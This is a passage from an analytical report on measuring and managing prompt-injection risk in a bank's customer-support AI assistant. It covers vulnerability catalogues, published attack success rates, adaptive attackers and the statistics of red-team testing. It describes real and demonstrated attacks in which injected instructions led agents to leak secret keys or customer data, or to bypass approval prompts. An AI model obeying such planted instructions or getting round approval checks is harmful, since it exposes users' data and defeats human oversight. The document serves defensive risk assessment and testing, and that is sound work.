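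The assumption that severity can be judged from the defect fails when the model is considered on its own. The Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a public catalogue of the kinds of mistake that lead to vulnerabilities, has an entry for prompt injection. According to the copy in Mondoo's *CWE 1427*, the effect on integrity and access control depends on how the application uses the model. If the assistant could only give out branch opening hours, the tester's invoice might at worst produce a wrong answer. Severity can also rise sharply when the bank adds a tool, even if the model stays the same. But the bank can still estimate severity from the abilities it chose to give the assistant.

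The assumption that the system stays as reviewed can hold for an AI component. A bank that runs a model on its own servers decides when to change it, as it does with the branch finder. If a provider hosts the model, the bank depends on the provider to keep the approved version available and unchanged. Even an unchanged assistant may become less safe as attackers discover new techniques. This happens to ordinary software too, but its supplier can usually issue a patch.

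All five assumptions are as sound as before for the ordinary code around the model, such as the login check and the refund limit.

### Is prompt injection a vulnerability?

If the bank records the tester's finding as a defect, nobody can close the record. The owner of the exception would have to keep renewing it, and each new wording of the attack could add another record. Some security researchers would say the bank is tracking the wrong thing.

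In *Prompt Injection Isn't a Vulnerability*, Thacker (2025) estimates that in about 95% of cases prompt injection is only the means of delivering an attack, and the vulnerability is what the application allows the model to do. For example, if an email assistant displays images from any website, an attacker's email can lead the model to put private information into an image's web address. The victim's browser then sends that information to the attacker when it loads the image. Blocking images from untrusted sites prevents this however the attacker words the email. Thacker, who earns rewards for reporting flaws, complains that some companies treat different bugs as duplicates because the reports all mention prompt injection.

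Miessler (2025), in *Is Prompt Injection a Vulnerability?*, replied the next day with a comparison to the Pope, who has to walk among crowds. Miessler argues that this exposure is a vulnerability even if the job requires it, and that calling it one might lead someone to suggest a hologram or a body double. Miessler worries that if people treat prompt injection as background risk, they will stop looking for models that can separate instructions from data. The history of SQL injection gives this worry some support. David C recalls that SQL injection dates from the 1990s and peaked around 2010, and that it took a decade of breaches to bring about the better defaults that have made it rare.

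The public catalogues are consistent with both views. According to GCVE's *CWE 1427*, CWE treats prompt injection as a form of command injection, which fits Miessler's comparison with SQL injection. A separate catalogue, Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), lists flaws in particular products, and CIRCL's *Common Weakness Enumeration* page links 32 of these to the prompt injection entry. One, listed in GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting*, affects a set of Amazon tools for building agents and could let injected text bypass the consent required before the agent runs a command. The record applies to versions before 0.8.0, so a company can check whether it has the flaw.

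A working group drafting guidance on which AI flaws belong in CVE told the CVE Board that most issues arise in applications of AI models, not in the models themselves. According to *No CVE No Problem*, by the security vendor Zafran, the group suggests generally excluding prompts that only evade a detector but allowing entries for prompts that cause a familiar security failure, such as exposing personal data.

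The bank can similarly record the model's vulnerability to injection once, as a lasting weakness of the whole system that the risk owner accepts and reviews. Whenever a tester finds a harmful action that injected text can make the assistant take, the bank can open a separate defect and assign it a developer and a deadline. This would avoid repeated, identical exceptions without hiding the underlying weakness.

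It would not cover everything. Thacker accepts that prompt injection is itself the vulnerability when an application relies on the model's judgement alone. His example is an AI analyst that reads security logs and raises alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs may cause it to ignore a real intrusion, and the only complete safeguard would be for a person to review everything, which defeats the purpose of the analyst. The bank's assistant has a milder version of this problem when it decides whether a complaint deserves a refund. Ordinary code can limit the amount, but it often can't verify the customer's story.

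### How different is ordinary software?

Most attacks seen so far involved familiar mistakes. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* traces eleven real attacks on AI agents to breaches of long-established security principles. In all eleven, information could flow somewhere it shouldn't, and at least six of the agents had more access than they needed.

One of the attacks targeted Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Instructions hidden in a file led it to read secret keys and send them out using ping, a command that checks whether another computer is reachable. Claude Code asked for human approval before running many commands that could send data to unknown sites, but it mistakenly ran ping without asking.

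Security teams therefore already know a good deal about how to limit these attacks, but applying that knowledge can be harder than with ordinary software. An ordinary app does a fixed set of jobs, so its developer can list in advance what it needs to access. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* notes that an agent's task can change during a conversation, and that turning a request in everyday language into exact permissions is still unsolved. The bank's assistant is easier to restrict than a general-purpose agent because it has only four abilities, and the bank can write rules for each.

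Conventional software also goes live with undiscovered flaws. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* reports that an AI model found several vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers, and combined them into a way to take complete control of a machine. The article gives a forecast of 50,000 to 70,000 new CVE entries in 2026. Participants at a forum held by the CVE Program (2026) stressed that more vulnerabilities don't automatically mean greater risk, since risk depends largely on whether attackers can reach and exploit them.

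Buffer overflows, which can make a program run an attacker's data as code, are an earlier example of a whole class of weakness. Pant and colleagues date their discovery to the 1970s and say that containing them took roughly three decades of layered defences. Organisations kept using vulnerable software throughout that period.

Risk owners have accepted weaknesses without a complete fix before, so approving the assistant would not set a precedent. The main difference is how much a provider can do after someone discovers an attack. Developers can fix a flaw in the Linux kernel, and organisations that install the fix no longer have that flaw. When someone discovers a new prompt injection, the provider can make it less likely to work, but similar attacks may still succeed. The bank then needs to know how often they succeed, which is rarely necessary in the process for conventional software.

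## How often do attacks on AI components succeed?

Security testers usually report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal under a stated test procedure. For prompt injection, rates published in 2026 range from zero to more than 90%, and one model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, has scored at both ends. Most of the variation comes from test conditions. A rate means little unless the tester also states the model's task, how many attempts the attacker had and whether safeguards around the model were on. It also matters whether the attack was adaptive, meaning someone designed or adjusted it against the particular defence.

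### What the model providers report

Model providers publish a system card with each major model, describing the model's abilities and safety test results. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, dated 1 September, breaks down the model's prompt-injection results by setting, number of attempts and safeguards. Anthropic announced the next version, Fable 5.2, on 9 November in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

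Anthropic's mildest test uses fixed attacks. Gray Swan, a security firm that runs public competitions in manipulating AI agents, selected 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. They cover 37 scenarios in which a successful attack would do irreversible harm, such as leaking private data or making an unintended payment. Single attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time, and an attacker with 15 attempts succeeded 1.0% of the time.

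The harshest test uses Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trains to get better with practice. Shade gets 200 attempts at each of 40 coding scenarios, all of which it has already practised on. A new version, trained for longer and on more varied attacks, succeeded in 57% of its attempts.

Anthropic ran most of the tests with and without its "probes", which inspect the text a tool returns and flag anything that looks like an injected instruction. In the browser test, it used "auto mode", which adds a second filter to block dangerous tool calls. The table shows the results for Fable 5.1, with the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

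| Setting | Attempts per scenario | How the attacker prepared | Success without these safeguards | Success with them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, earlier Shade | 200 | Practised on the same scenarios | 9.26% of attempts, 31 of 40 scenarios | 2.05%, 18 of 40 |
| Coding, stronger Shade | 200 | Practised longer on the same scenarios | 56.87%, 38 of 40 | 12.80%, 36 of 40 |
| Operating a computer's screen | 200 | Practised on the same scenarios | 0.07%, 2 of 14 | 0.07%, 2 of 14 |
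| Browsing the web | 10 | Developed attacks against an older Claude model | 2.64%, 10 of 110 | 0%, 0 of 110 |

The bank's assistant would not write code or browse the web, so the closest setting is tool use. In the fixed-attack test, the success rate for tool use was 0.0% even with 15 attempts, compared with 4.1% when the model operated a computer's screen. That is encouraging for the bank, but Anthropic reports no adaptive test of tool use.

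Much of Fable 5.1's apparent vulnerability to attacks in coding comes from a different model. When one of Anthropic's filters flags a request as possible hacking, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. In the test with the stronger Shade, about 64% of requests went to the older model, and every successful attack came through its replies. No attack succeeded in the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself. A bank that approves one model may therefore depend partly on another. Bank customers mostly ask about fees and addresses, so they would probably trigger a hacking filter less often than programmers do.

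Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 reported that the model matched or outperformed Opus 5 on every prompt-injection test. This offers limited reassurance, because the stronger Shade had succeeded in 91% of attempts against Opus 5 without probes and 18% with them. Anthropic also found Opus 5.5 more likely than earlier models to follow some malicious instructions.

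OpenAI introduced its own automated attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026). According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*, about 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct attacks worked against GPT-5.6 Sol, the version of GPT-5.6 with the highest indirect rate. In OpenAI's tests of indirect injection, the average success rate was 3.77%. If the bank's assistant followed the same pattern, a customer's uploaded invoice would be a bigger worry than anything an attacker typed into the chat. TechRepublic adds that these percentages describe attempts in OpenAI's test environments, not the probability of a breach in a working product.

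### Measurements from outside the providers

PromptArmor, an AI-security company, tested newer models in *FrontierBreach*. It took realistic office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy, and added attacks modelled on ones its researchers had discovered. The attacker's goals included stealing data, installing ransomware and changing systems without permission. PromptArmor set the number of attempts (k) to five and ran every model at medium effort.

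| Model | Attack success rate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 2.4% | ±2.2 points |
| Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 4.3% | ±2.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 7.6% | ±3.8 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 10.0% | ±4.2 |
| Muse Wonder (Meta) | 15.2% | ±5.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 33.3% | ±6.7 |
| Grok 4.5 (xAI) | 91.4% | ±4.0 |

The margins of error for models ranked next to each other overlap, so the order near the top is uncertain, but the gap between the top and the bottom is much too large to be chance. A bank that chose its model on price alone could end up with one that fails several times as often as the best.

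Both these figures and the providers' come from companies with a commercial interest in the results. PromptArmor sells protection against the attacks it measures, and it advertises its benchmark as having the highest success rates against leading models. Anthropic and OpenAI sell the models. Gray Swan is independent of any one provider, but it sells automated attack testing and built its benchmark with model developers and government institutes in the UK and US.

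Their results differ accordingly. OpenAI's indirect tests gave GPT-5.6 Sol an attack success rate of 3.77%, while PromptArmor got 33.3% for the same model. On Gray Swan's fixed attacks, Anthropic reports that its models did far better than all the others it compared. Between 24% and 53% of attackers given 15 attempts succeeded against most of those other models. On PromptArmor's tasks, newer models from Google and OpenAI did at least as well as Anthropic's. Each company chose different tasks, attacks and rules, so the results can differ without anyone cheating. The bank therefore can't compare a rate from one test with a rate from another.

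A model's score on the same benchmark can also change because the benchmark is revised. In July, Gray Swan's attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts, according to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*. By September the figure was 4.8%. Anthropic had by then added nine scenarios and 670 attacks and started including replies from the older fallback model, so the rise doesn't show that Opus 5 itself got worse.

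### What happens when the attacker adapts

The best-known evidence on adaptive attacks is *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), by Nasr and colleagues, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. They examined 12 published defences against prompt injection and jailbreaking. Some added text to the prompt telling the model to ignore commands in documents. Others retrained the model, filtered its input, or planted a secret that the model would fail to repeat if an attacker had taken control. Their inventors had reported attack success rates close to zero for most of these defences.

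Nasr and colleagues then attacked each defence again, adapting the attacks to it. Some attacks came from programs that generated many variations, scored the results and built on the best ones. Others came from people, more than 500 of whom took part in an online competition. The adapted attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12 defences.

The researchers had far more attempts and information than most criminals would, so their 90% success rate does not predict how often attacks on the bank would succeed. But their result undermines the original near-zero rates, which came from testing the defences against attacks that already existed when the defences were designed.

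Anthropic's results contain a similar jump. The earlier version of Shade succeeded in 2.68% of its attempts against Opus 5, and the stronger version in 90.93%. Gray Swan used the same 40 scenarios both times. A bank that had read only the earlier figure would have thought the model fairly secure.

The 0% for web browsing calls for the same caution, because the attackers in that test developed their attacks against Claude Opus 4.7, and Anthropic describes no attempt to rework them to get past auto mode. The result is good evidence that auto mode stops attacks of that kind, but much weaker evidence that it would stop someone who sets out to defeat it.

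Anthropic argues that it deliberately favors the attacker in its tests with Shade, because real attackers usually don't know how a company has set up its system, and repeated attempts make detection more likely. This is a fair point about a company's internal coding agent, but it applies less to a customer-facing assistant. A fraudster can open an account at the bank, talk to the assistant for weeks and learn how it responds. The bank can watch for customers who behave like this, but only if someone reviews the logs.

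### What has improved since 2025

Models have become harder to manipulate with known attacks. In late 2025, a single strong attack from Gray Swan succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7% of cases, and the success rate rose to 33.6% with ten attempts, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Rates for some rival models were as high as 92%. The tests have changed since then, but the 0.7% attack success rate against Fable 5.1 after ten attempts is low enough to suggest real progress.

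Computer use has become much more resistant to attack. VentureBeat reported that attackers given 200 attempts eventually succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, in 78.6% of cases without safeguards and 57.1% with them. In September, attackers given the same number of attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in only two of 14 scenarios.

PromptArmor gave old and new models the same test, so its results allow a cleaner comparison. The attack success rate fell from 33.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 7.6% for GPT-6 Astra, and from 91.4% for xAI's Grok 4.5 to 33.3% for Grok 4.7. But newer models weren't always safer, as the rate rose from 31.4% for Moonshot's Kimi K3 to 50.0% for the later Kimi K3.1 Pro.

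Cheaper models matter to the bank too, since a support assistant answers many simple questions and customers expect quick replies. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic's new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* that Claude Haiku 5.5, Anthropic's budget model for such work, has also become much better at ignoring hidden commands.

Better automated attackers have probably contributed to these gains. OpenAI built one, GPT-Red, because its latest models did so well on common tests that the tests no longer revealed much. An automated attacker can look for new weaknesses before a model is released, and OpenAI can then train the model to resist them. However, criminals can also automate their attacks.

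Safeguards outside the model have improved the results further in some settings. Probes cut the stronger Shade's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13%, though they made no difference in computer use, where few attacks worked even without them. Anthropic runs these probes in many of its own products. A bank that builds its own assistant on the same model needs to find out whether the probes are included, because if they aren't, the rates without safeguards apply.

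### How attempts add up

A rate per attempt understates the danger from a persistent attacker. Suppose each attempt succeeds 1% of the time and the attempts are independent, so that one result says nothing about the next. The attacker fails once with probability 0.99, and fails 100 times in a row with probability 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 63%

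If an attack has a 1% chance of success on each independent attempt, the chance that it succeeds at least once in 500 attempts is above 99%. For any success rate p and number of attempts n, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

Real attempts are not independent, so the formula can be badly wrong. The table below compares the formula's estimates, calculated from published results, with what the testers found. In the last two rows, the estimate is based on the average success rate across all attempts without the extra safeguards, and the observed figure is the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

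| Test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Predicted if independent | Measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, Gray Swan's attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, computer use | 17.8% | 200 | Almost 100% | 78.6% |
| Claude Fable 5, computer use | 2.50% | 200 | 99% | 43% |
| Claude Fable 5.1, web browsing | 2.64% | 10 | 23% | 9% |

The formula predicts too many successes in every row, mainly because some situations are much easier to attack than others. If half of all scenarios give the attacker a 2% chance per attempt and the other half give no chance, the average is still 1%, but at least one of 100 attempts succeeds in only about 43% of scenarios, and no number of attempts can raise that figure above 50%. Successes were similarly concentrated when Shade attacked Opus 5 in computer use. Five of 2,800 attempts succeeded, all in one of the 14 scenarios.

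This is good news only if the bank's assistant resembles the difficult scenarios. An average of 0.18% could come from an assistant that nobody can manipulate or from one with a single task that attackers can exploit repeatedly. The bank would learn more from a separate rate for each harmful action, such as changing a phone number, than from one average.

The formula does not account for how attackers and defenders adapt. Each failure may show an attacker what to change, so the hundredth attempt can have a better chance than the first. Once a wording works, the attacker will reuse it, and the next attempt may be almost certain to succeed. Defenders can reduce the chance of success by blocking an account after several suspicious messages or by training a filter on failed attacks.

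The same problem appears when one attacker targets many people. Anthropic points out that an attacker can send the same email to a thousand inboxes without choosing a victim. Suppose a fraudster sends a fake invoice to 10,000 of the bank's customers, they all upload it, and each upload has a 0.1% chance of succeeding. The expected number of victims is ten, and if the uploads were independent, the actual number would nearly always be close to that. But every customer uses the same model with the same instructions, so the invoice may fail for everybody or work for thousands. The expected number is still ten, but a risk owner who planned for ten victims would be unprepared for thousands.

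How many trials a tester needs before claiming a low rate is a separate problem, and so is whether any rate is low enough.

### Attacks on real customer-facing assistants

Tests measure how often a model follows an attacker's instructions, but the loss depends on what the attacker can then do. In the Instagram breach, attackers could start password resets on other people's accounts.

An attack in August 2025 involved Drift, an AI chat assistant that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported that attackers stole the digital tokens that connected Drift to its users' Salesforce databases, which hold customer records and support cases. Over about ten days, the attackers copied large amounts of data and searched it for passwords and cloud access keys. Google said the theft might have affected more than 700 organisations.

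Anyone who held Drift's tokens had its standing access to each company's customer records, so the attackers could take the data without manipulating a model. The data would have been lost even if the assistant's attack success rate had been zero. A bank would have to protect its assistant's credentials as carefully as a senior employee's, and give those credentials as little access as possible.

In September 2025, Noma Security, which sells security for AI agents, demonstrated a prompt injection attack on Agentforce, Salesforce's platform for AI agents. An outsider could hide instructions in a web form meant for sales enquiries. When an employee later asked the agent about the enquiry, the agent could collect customer data and send it to the outsider. Nobody reported a real theft.

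The attack worked because the agent could both read customer records and send data to a web address that Salesforce still trusted although its registration had expired. Noma bought the address for about $5. Salesforce responded by enforcing a list of trusted addresses, which blocks that route even when the hidden instructions mislead the model.

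## What can a security test prove about the remaining risk?

Suppose the bank's testers run 300 attacks on the support assistant and none succeeds. The true success rate may be zero, or it may be a small number that 300 attacks were too few to reveal. A simple rule gives the largest rate that remains plausible. If an event has not happened in n independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about:

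3 / n

By the rule of three, if 300 trials produce no failures, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 1%. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, who may be tempted to assume that a complication they haven't yet seen doesn't happen.

The rule excludes success rates that would make a clean run unlikely. If each attack had a 1% chance of success, all 300 would fail with probability 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Higher rates would make a clean run less likely still, so the testers can reasonably rule them out. They can't rule out a rate of 0.5%, because an assistant with that rate would still pass 22% of the time.

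A 1% limit is not very reassuring for a bank. If customers uploaded 10,000 malicious invoices, 100 attacks could succeed without contradicting the test. Lowering the limit to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 trials without a successful attack, and lowering it to one in a million would take about three million. A single successful attack in the 300 trials would raise the limit to about 1.6%.

### How far a clean result should change the bank's mind

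The 3/n rule doesn't tell the bank whether it has enough evidence to go live. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) addresses this question for red-teaming, in which testers act as attackers. Kaur compares two hypotheses. Each attack succeeds with probability p_u if the system has elevated risk, and with a lower probability, p_s, if its risk is acceptable. Kaur usually sets p_s at half of p_u, because 50% is the most common improvement claimed in safety reports.

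The bank starts with some odds that the assistant has elevated risk. A clean result multiplies those odds by the likelihood ratio:

Λ = [(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]ⁿ

Here n is the number of independent trials, 1 − p_u is the chance that one attack fails against a system with elevated risk, and 1 − p_s is that chance for a system with acceptable risk. A ratio of 1 is no evidence, and a ratio close to 0 is strong evidence that the risk is acceptable.

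Suppose an assistant with elevated risk fails 1% of trials (p_u) and one without it fails 0.5% (p_s). After 300 clean trials, the likelihood ratio is 0.22, so a bank that started with a 50% estimate of the chance of elevated risk should lower it to 18%. If the two rates were 0.1% and 0.05%, the same 300 trials would lower the estimate only to 46%. Clean results are weaker evidence when failures are rarer, because even a risky system would probably pass.

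Rearranging the formula gives the number of trials the bank needs:

n ≥ ln τ / ln[(1 − p_u) / (1 − p_s)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and τ (tau) is the highest likelihood ratio the bank will accept. A τ of 0.1 means that a clean result must cut the odds of elevated risk to at most a tenth of what they were before the test. Kaur calculated the number of trials for several standards of evidence and several values of p_u, with p_s always half of p_u.

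| Standard of evidence | p_u = 1 in 100 | p_u = 1 in 1,000 | p_u = 1 in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odds of elevated risk halve (τ = 0.5) | 138 | 1,386 | 13,862 |
| A system with elevated risk has less than a 5% chance of a clean run | 299 | 2,995 | 29,956 |
| Odds fall to a tenth (τ = 0.1) | 458 | 4,602 | 46,049 |
| Odds fall to a hundredth (τ = 0.01) | 915 | 9,204 | 92,097 |

The row that begins with 299 is the 3/n rule in another form. Unlike the other rows, it does not account for how often an acceptable system would pass.

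Kaur defines a test's "evidential ceiling" as the largest factor by which one result can shift the odds within a fixed testing budget. For a fixed list of attacks, the strongest possible evidence of safety is a clean run of the longest list the budget allows. With 100,000 trials, even a clean run can't halve the odds if p_u is below about 1 in 72,000. Summarising or reformatting the results can't raise the ceiling. Stricter scoring might raise it by counting borderline failures that happen more often.

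Kaur uses these figures to argue against dismissing safety benchmarks as worthless. AdvBench, a public set of 520 harmful requests, is large enough to cut the odds of elevated risk to a tenth when p_u is 1%. But when p_u is 1 in 10,000, a system with elevated risk would pass the same benchmark about 95% of the time.

If p_u is 1%, a system with elevated risk should fail about five times in 520 trials, so under the formula a single failure is evidence that the risk is acceptable. Security teams should handle this result carefully. It is correct about rates, but an attacker who finds the one invoice that causes the failure can send it to every customer. Kaur recognises that a reproduced failure also proves that the model can cause the harm, which no number of clean trials can disprove.

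Herley (2016), in *Unfalsifiability of security claims*, treats this asymmetry as the central fact of computer security. We can observe that a system is insecure, but not that it is secure, because an attack may not have happened yet. This argument applies to claims about an unlimited future. A test could refute a narrower claim, such as "fewer than 1% of these attacks succeed", which is the kind of claim Kaur's formula supports.

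### Deriving the standard from the cost of a mistake

A bank could pick whichever value of τ its testing budget happens to meet. Kaur instead derives τ from the costs of the two possible mistakes, which are approving a system with elevated risk and delaying an acceptable one. The bank should approve only if:

chance of elevated risk × cost of a wrong approval ≤ chance of acceptable risk × cost of a needless delay

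Let L be the cost of a wrong approval divided by the cost of a needless delay. The condition then requires the odds of elevated risk after the test to be no more than 1/L. Those odds equal the odds before the test, O₀, multiplied by the likelihood ratio. The highest acceptable ratio is therefore:

τ = 1 / (L × O₀)

Suppose a wrong approval would cost £10 million and a needless delay £100,000 (both figures are invented), so L is 100. If the bank starts with even odds, τ is 0.01, and the last row of the table applies. The bank needs about 915 clean trials if it is worried about a success rate of 1 in 100, 9,204 for 1 in 1,000 and 92,097 for 1 in 10,000.

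This rule requires the bank to state what a mistake would cost before anyone knows the test result. It also makes the standard stricter for more dangerous abilities, since a wrongly changed phone number costs far more than a wrongly refunded fee.

But the number of clean trials needed depends heavily on the starting odds, which are hard to justify for a new kind of system. With p_u at 1%, a bank that starts with odds of 1 to 10 needs 458 clean trials, while one that starts with 10 to 1 needs 1,372. A team in a hurry could argue for optimistic odds, much as it might argue for a lower severity score. It could also reduce L by counting the bank's own losses and leaving out its customers'. The rule is more useful if someone outside the project sets the starting odds and L.

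### Why a high attack success rate can mislead

Kaur extends the same reasoning to testers who adapt their attacks as they go. Here q₁ is the chance that a whole testing campaign finds a harmful failure in a system with elevated risk, and q₀ is the chance that it finds one in an acceptable system. The table uses Kaur's illustrative values to show how the odds change when a campaign finds nothing.

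| q₁ | q₀ | Odds of elevated risk after one clean campaign |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | Fall to a ninth |
| 90% | 85% | Fall to two thirds |
| 90% | 90% | Stay the same |

All three campaigns are equally good at breaking risky systems, but only the one with a q₀ of 10% distinguishes risky systems well from acceptable ones. A fixed list of attacks with a p_u of 1 in 1,000 would need about 4,400 prompts to provide as much evidence as one clean campaign with a q₀ of 10%. Five clean campaigns with a q₀ of 85% would provide slightly less evidence than that one campaign.

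A campaign could have a high q₀, the probability of breaking an acceptably safe assistant, if the testers had advantages that no real attacker would have. For example, testers who can inspect the model's internals and make unlimited attempts might break every assistant they try, including one that is safe enough in practice. Their success would give developers something to fix, but it would not help the risk owner decide whether the tested assistant is worse than an acceptable one. An attack success rate can't reveal this problem because it doesn't include q₀.

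Kaur warns against counting each prompt in an adaptive campaign as a separate trial. A tester who sends 100 messages, each based on the reply to the last, has run one trial. A second trial would need a fresh start, with a different tester or at least nothing carried over from the first.

### Measuring rare failures with fewer trials

Kaur says the limits would change if someone found a way to test for rare failures without the number of trials growing in proportion to their rarity. Researchers have since made progress on a narrow version of this problem.

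*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) alters a copy of a language model so that it produces a chosen failure much more often. It counts the copy's failures, weighting each by how likely the original model was to produce the same text. For some events with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, this method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as simple random sampling. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) keeps the original model but devotes more of the sampling to half-written replies that seem to be heading towards a failure. *SCARCE* (2026) adapts an older engineering technique that can estimate a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 from about 100,000 samples, where simple random sampling needs 10 million.

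Yang and colleagues used models with at most 2.6 billion parameters, which are tiny by commercial standards. Their method needs access to the model's internal numbers, which a model provider has but a bank that rents a model does not. They also keep the prompt fixed, so the method could estimate how often one particular invoice would succeed if a million customers uploaded it, but not whether a fraudster could write one that succeeds more often.

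### Trials that repeat one another

All the figures in Kaur's first table assume independent trials, but testers rarely write 300 unrelated attacks. They usually write a few and vary the wording, so if one version fails, the others probably will too.

Statisticians correct for this by dividing the number of trials by the design effect:

1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of attacks in each group of variants, and ρ (rho) measures how closely results within a group agree, from 0 for no relationship to 1 for identical results. Suppose the bank's 300 attacks consist of 25 variants of each of 12 invoices, and ρ is 0.1. The design effect is 3.4, so the 300 trials provide about as much information as 88 independent ones, and the upper limit on the success rate rises from 1% to roughly 3.4%. Kaur calls this correction an approximation and recommends a fuller statistical model when the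 groups matter a lot.

Repeating the same attack causes a similar problem. In 2023, Anthropic reported that 4 of 328 prompts led its Claude 2 model to give a response worse than a standard refusal. It sampled five responses to each prompt, for a total of 1,640, but didn't report how many of those were harmful. Kaur points out that readers can therefore estimate the share of prompts that sometimes cause harm, but not the share of harmful responses, which is what users experience.

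### Attacks unlike the real ones

A security test in which every attack fails is evidence about the attacks it included. It gives no upper bound on the success rate of other attacks unless the bank has a reason to think they would behave similarly. For example, testers might upload 10,000 malicious typed invoices without one succeeding, and a fraudster might then succeed with a photograph of a handwritten letter.

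Kaur compared two public benchmarks with 9,089 real messages to chatbots and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the real messages. Most of those messages came from ordinary users, so the result doesn't prove that the benchmarks are unlike real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of real attacks to compare the benchmarks with, and thinks that building one is more urgent than enlarging the benchmarks.

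The range of techniques matters as well as the number of attacks. *AutoPI* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) uses a catalogue of 132 ways to construct a prompt injection, grouped into six classes, and reports that the usual agent benchmarks cover only two to four of these classes. Its automated attacker tries every entry and then reworks the attempts that fail. In a simulated office environment, it found working attacks for more than 90% of the catalogue's main techniques against one open model, Qwen3.6-35B, while no other attacker in the study got above 65%.

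Even a strong adaptive attacker can overlook a technique. Damianakis and Psounis cite a test in which Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general adaptive attacker in 60% of scenarios, but only 36% when the attacker used only text that imitates a new turn in the conversation. A bank that had seen only the general result would have underestimated the risk. They also report that when Anthropic trained a model to recognise injections in the results of tool calls, early versions became more likely to obey instructions in text that a user had pasted. The bank would need to test both tool results and pasted text, since customers may paste a suspicious email into the chat instead of uploading it.

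Developers can also weaken a test by preparing for it. *Zero-failure testing of binary classifiers* (2024) considers systems whose developers have already tuned them to pass with no failures. A face-matching company that knows which photographs the bank will use could adjust its product until none of them causes a false match. If the bank's testers show the developers which attacks succeeded, the testers need new attacks for the retest.

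### Mistakes in scoring

Someone or something has to judge whether each attack succeeded. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, show how a judge's errors change the result:

measured rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

When attacks rarely succeed, most of the reported successes may be false alarms. For example, a judge might recognise 90% of real successes (its true positive rate) and wrongly count 1% of failed attacks as successes (its false positive rate). If 0.1% of attacks actually succeed, the measured success rate is about 1.1%, or 11 times the true rate.

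*Agentic Security* (2026) describes an automated test that reported many successful jailbreaks, most of which were refusals that quoted the forbidden phrase. The default scorers in many testing tools look for certain words. According to *Agentic Security*, they recognise about 90% of real successes but also flag about 30% of harmless replies. If 1% of attacks succeeded, only about 3% of the successes reported by such a scorer would be real.

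Language models used as judges can also be inaccurate. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares several with 6,642 human labels and finds that on average they judged responses to attacks only slightly better than chance. Some attacks scored well mainly because the judge wrongly marked the responses as harmful. People labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, so the comparison can't show how many harmful responses that judge missed.

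When a test reports no successful attacks, the judge's misses matter more than its false alarms. If the bank's judge detects only half of successful attacks, 300 trials with no reported success put the upper limit on the attack success rate at about 2%, not 1%.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) offers a way to correct for the judge's errors. People label a small sample of responses to estimate the judge's two error rates, and the tester then adjusts the pass mark for those errors and for the uncertainty in the estimates. In one of the paper's illustrations, 100 human labels support a test of 10,000 responses, but the test is meant to rule out a failure rate of 25%. Ruling out a rate of 1% would be harder, because 100 random responses would contain about one real failure, too few to estimate the share of failures the judge misses.

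The bank can avoid much of this difficulty by using ordinary code to check whether the phone number on a test account has changed or a refund has gone out. It still needs a more fallible judge to detect leaks of information, because the assistant might reveal a balance in words that a simple search would miss.

### Attackers who wait or learn

Even a large and accurately scored test happens before the system goes live. Singh (2026), in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries*, considers an attacker who already has access during the assessment but does nothing until the system is approved. Everything the testers observe is then the same as it would be without an attacker, so no test can detect the difference. If nobody can withdraw the approval, the expected number of extra harmful events is at least:

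uses after approval × increase in the harm rate × chance that a system without an attacker is approved

A stricter test would reduce the harm only if it also rejected more systems that nobody has attacked. Singh tried the strategy on a simulated banking agent. After approval, the agent broke its security rules in 96 of 192 tasks when the attacker became active, and in none of 191 completed tasks when the attacker stayed inactive. The agent ran on GPT-4.1 mini, an old model, so these numbers don't predict how often a current model would fail, but the mathematical argument applies to any model.

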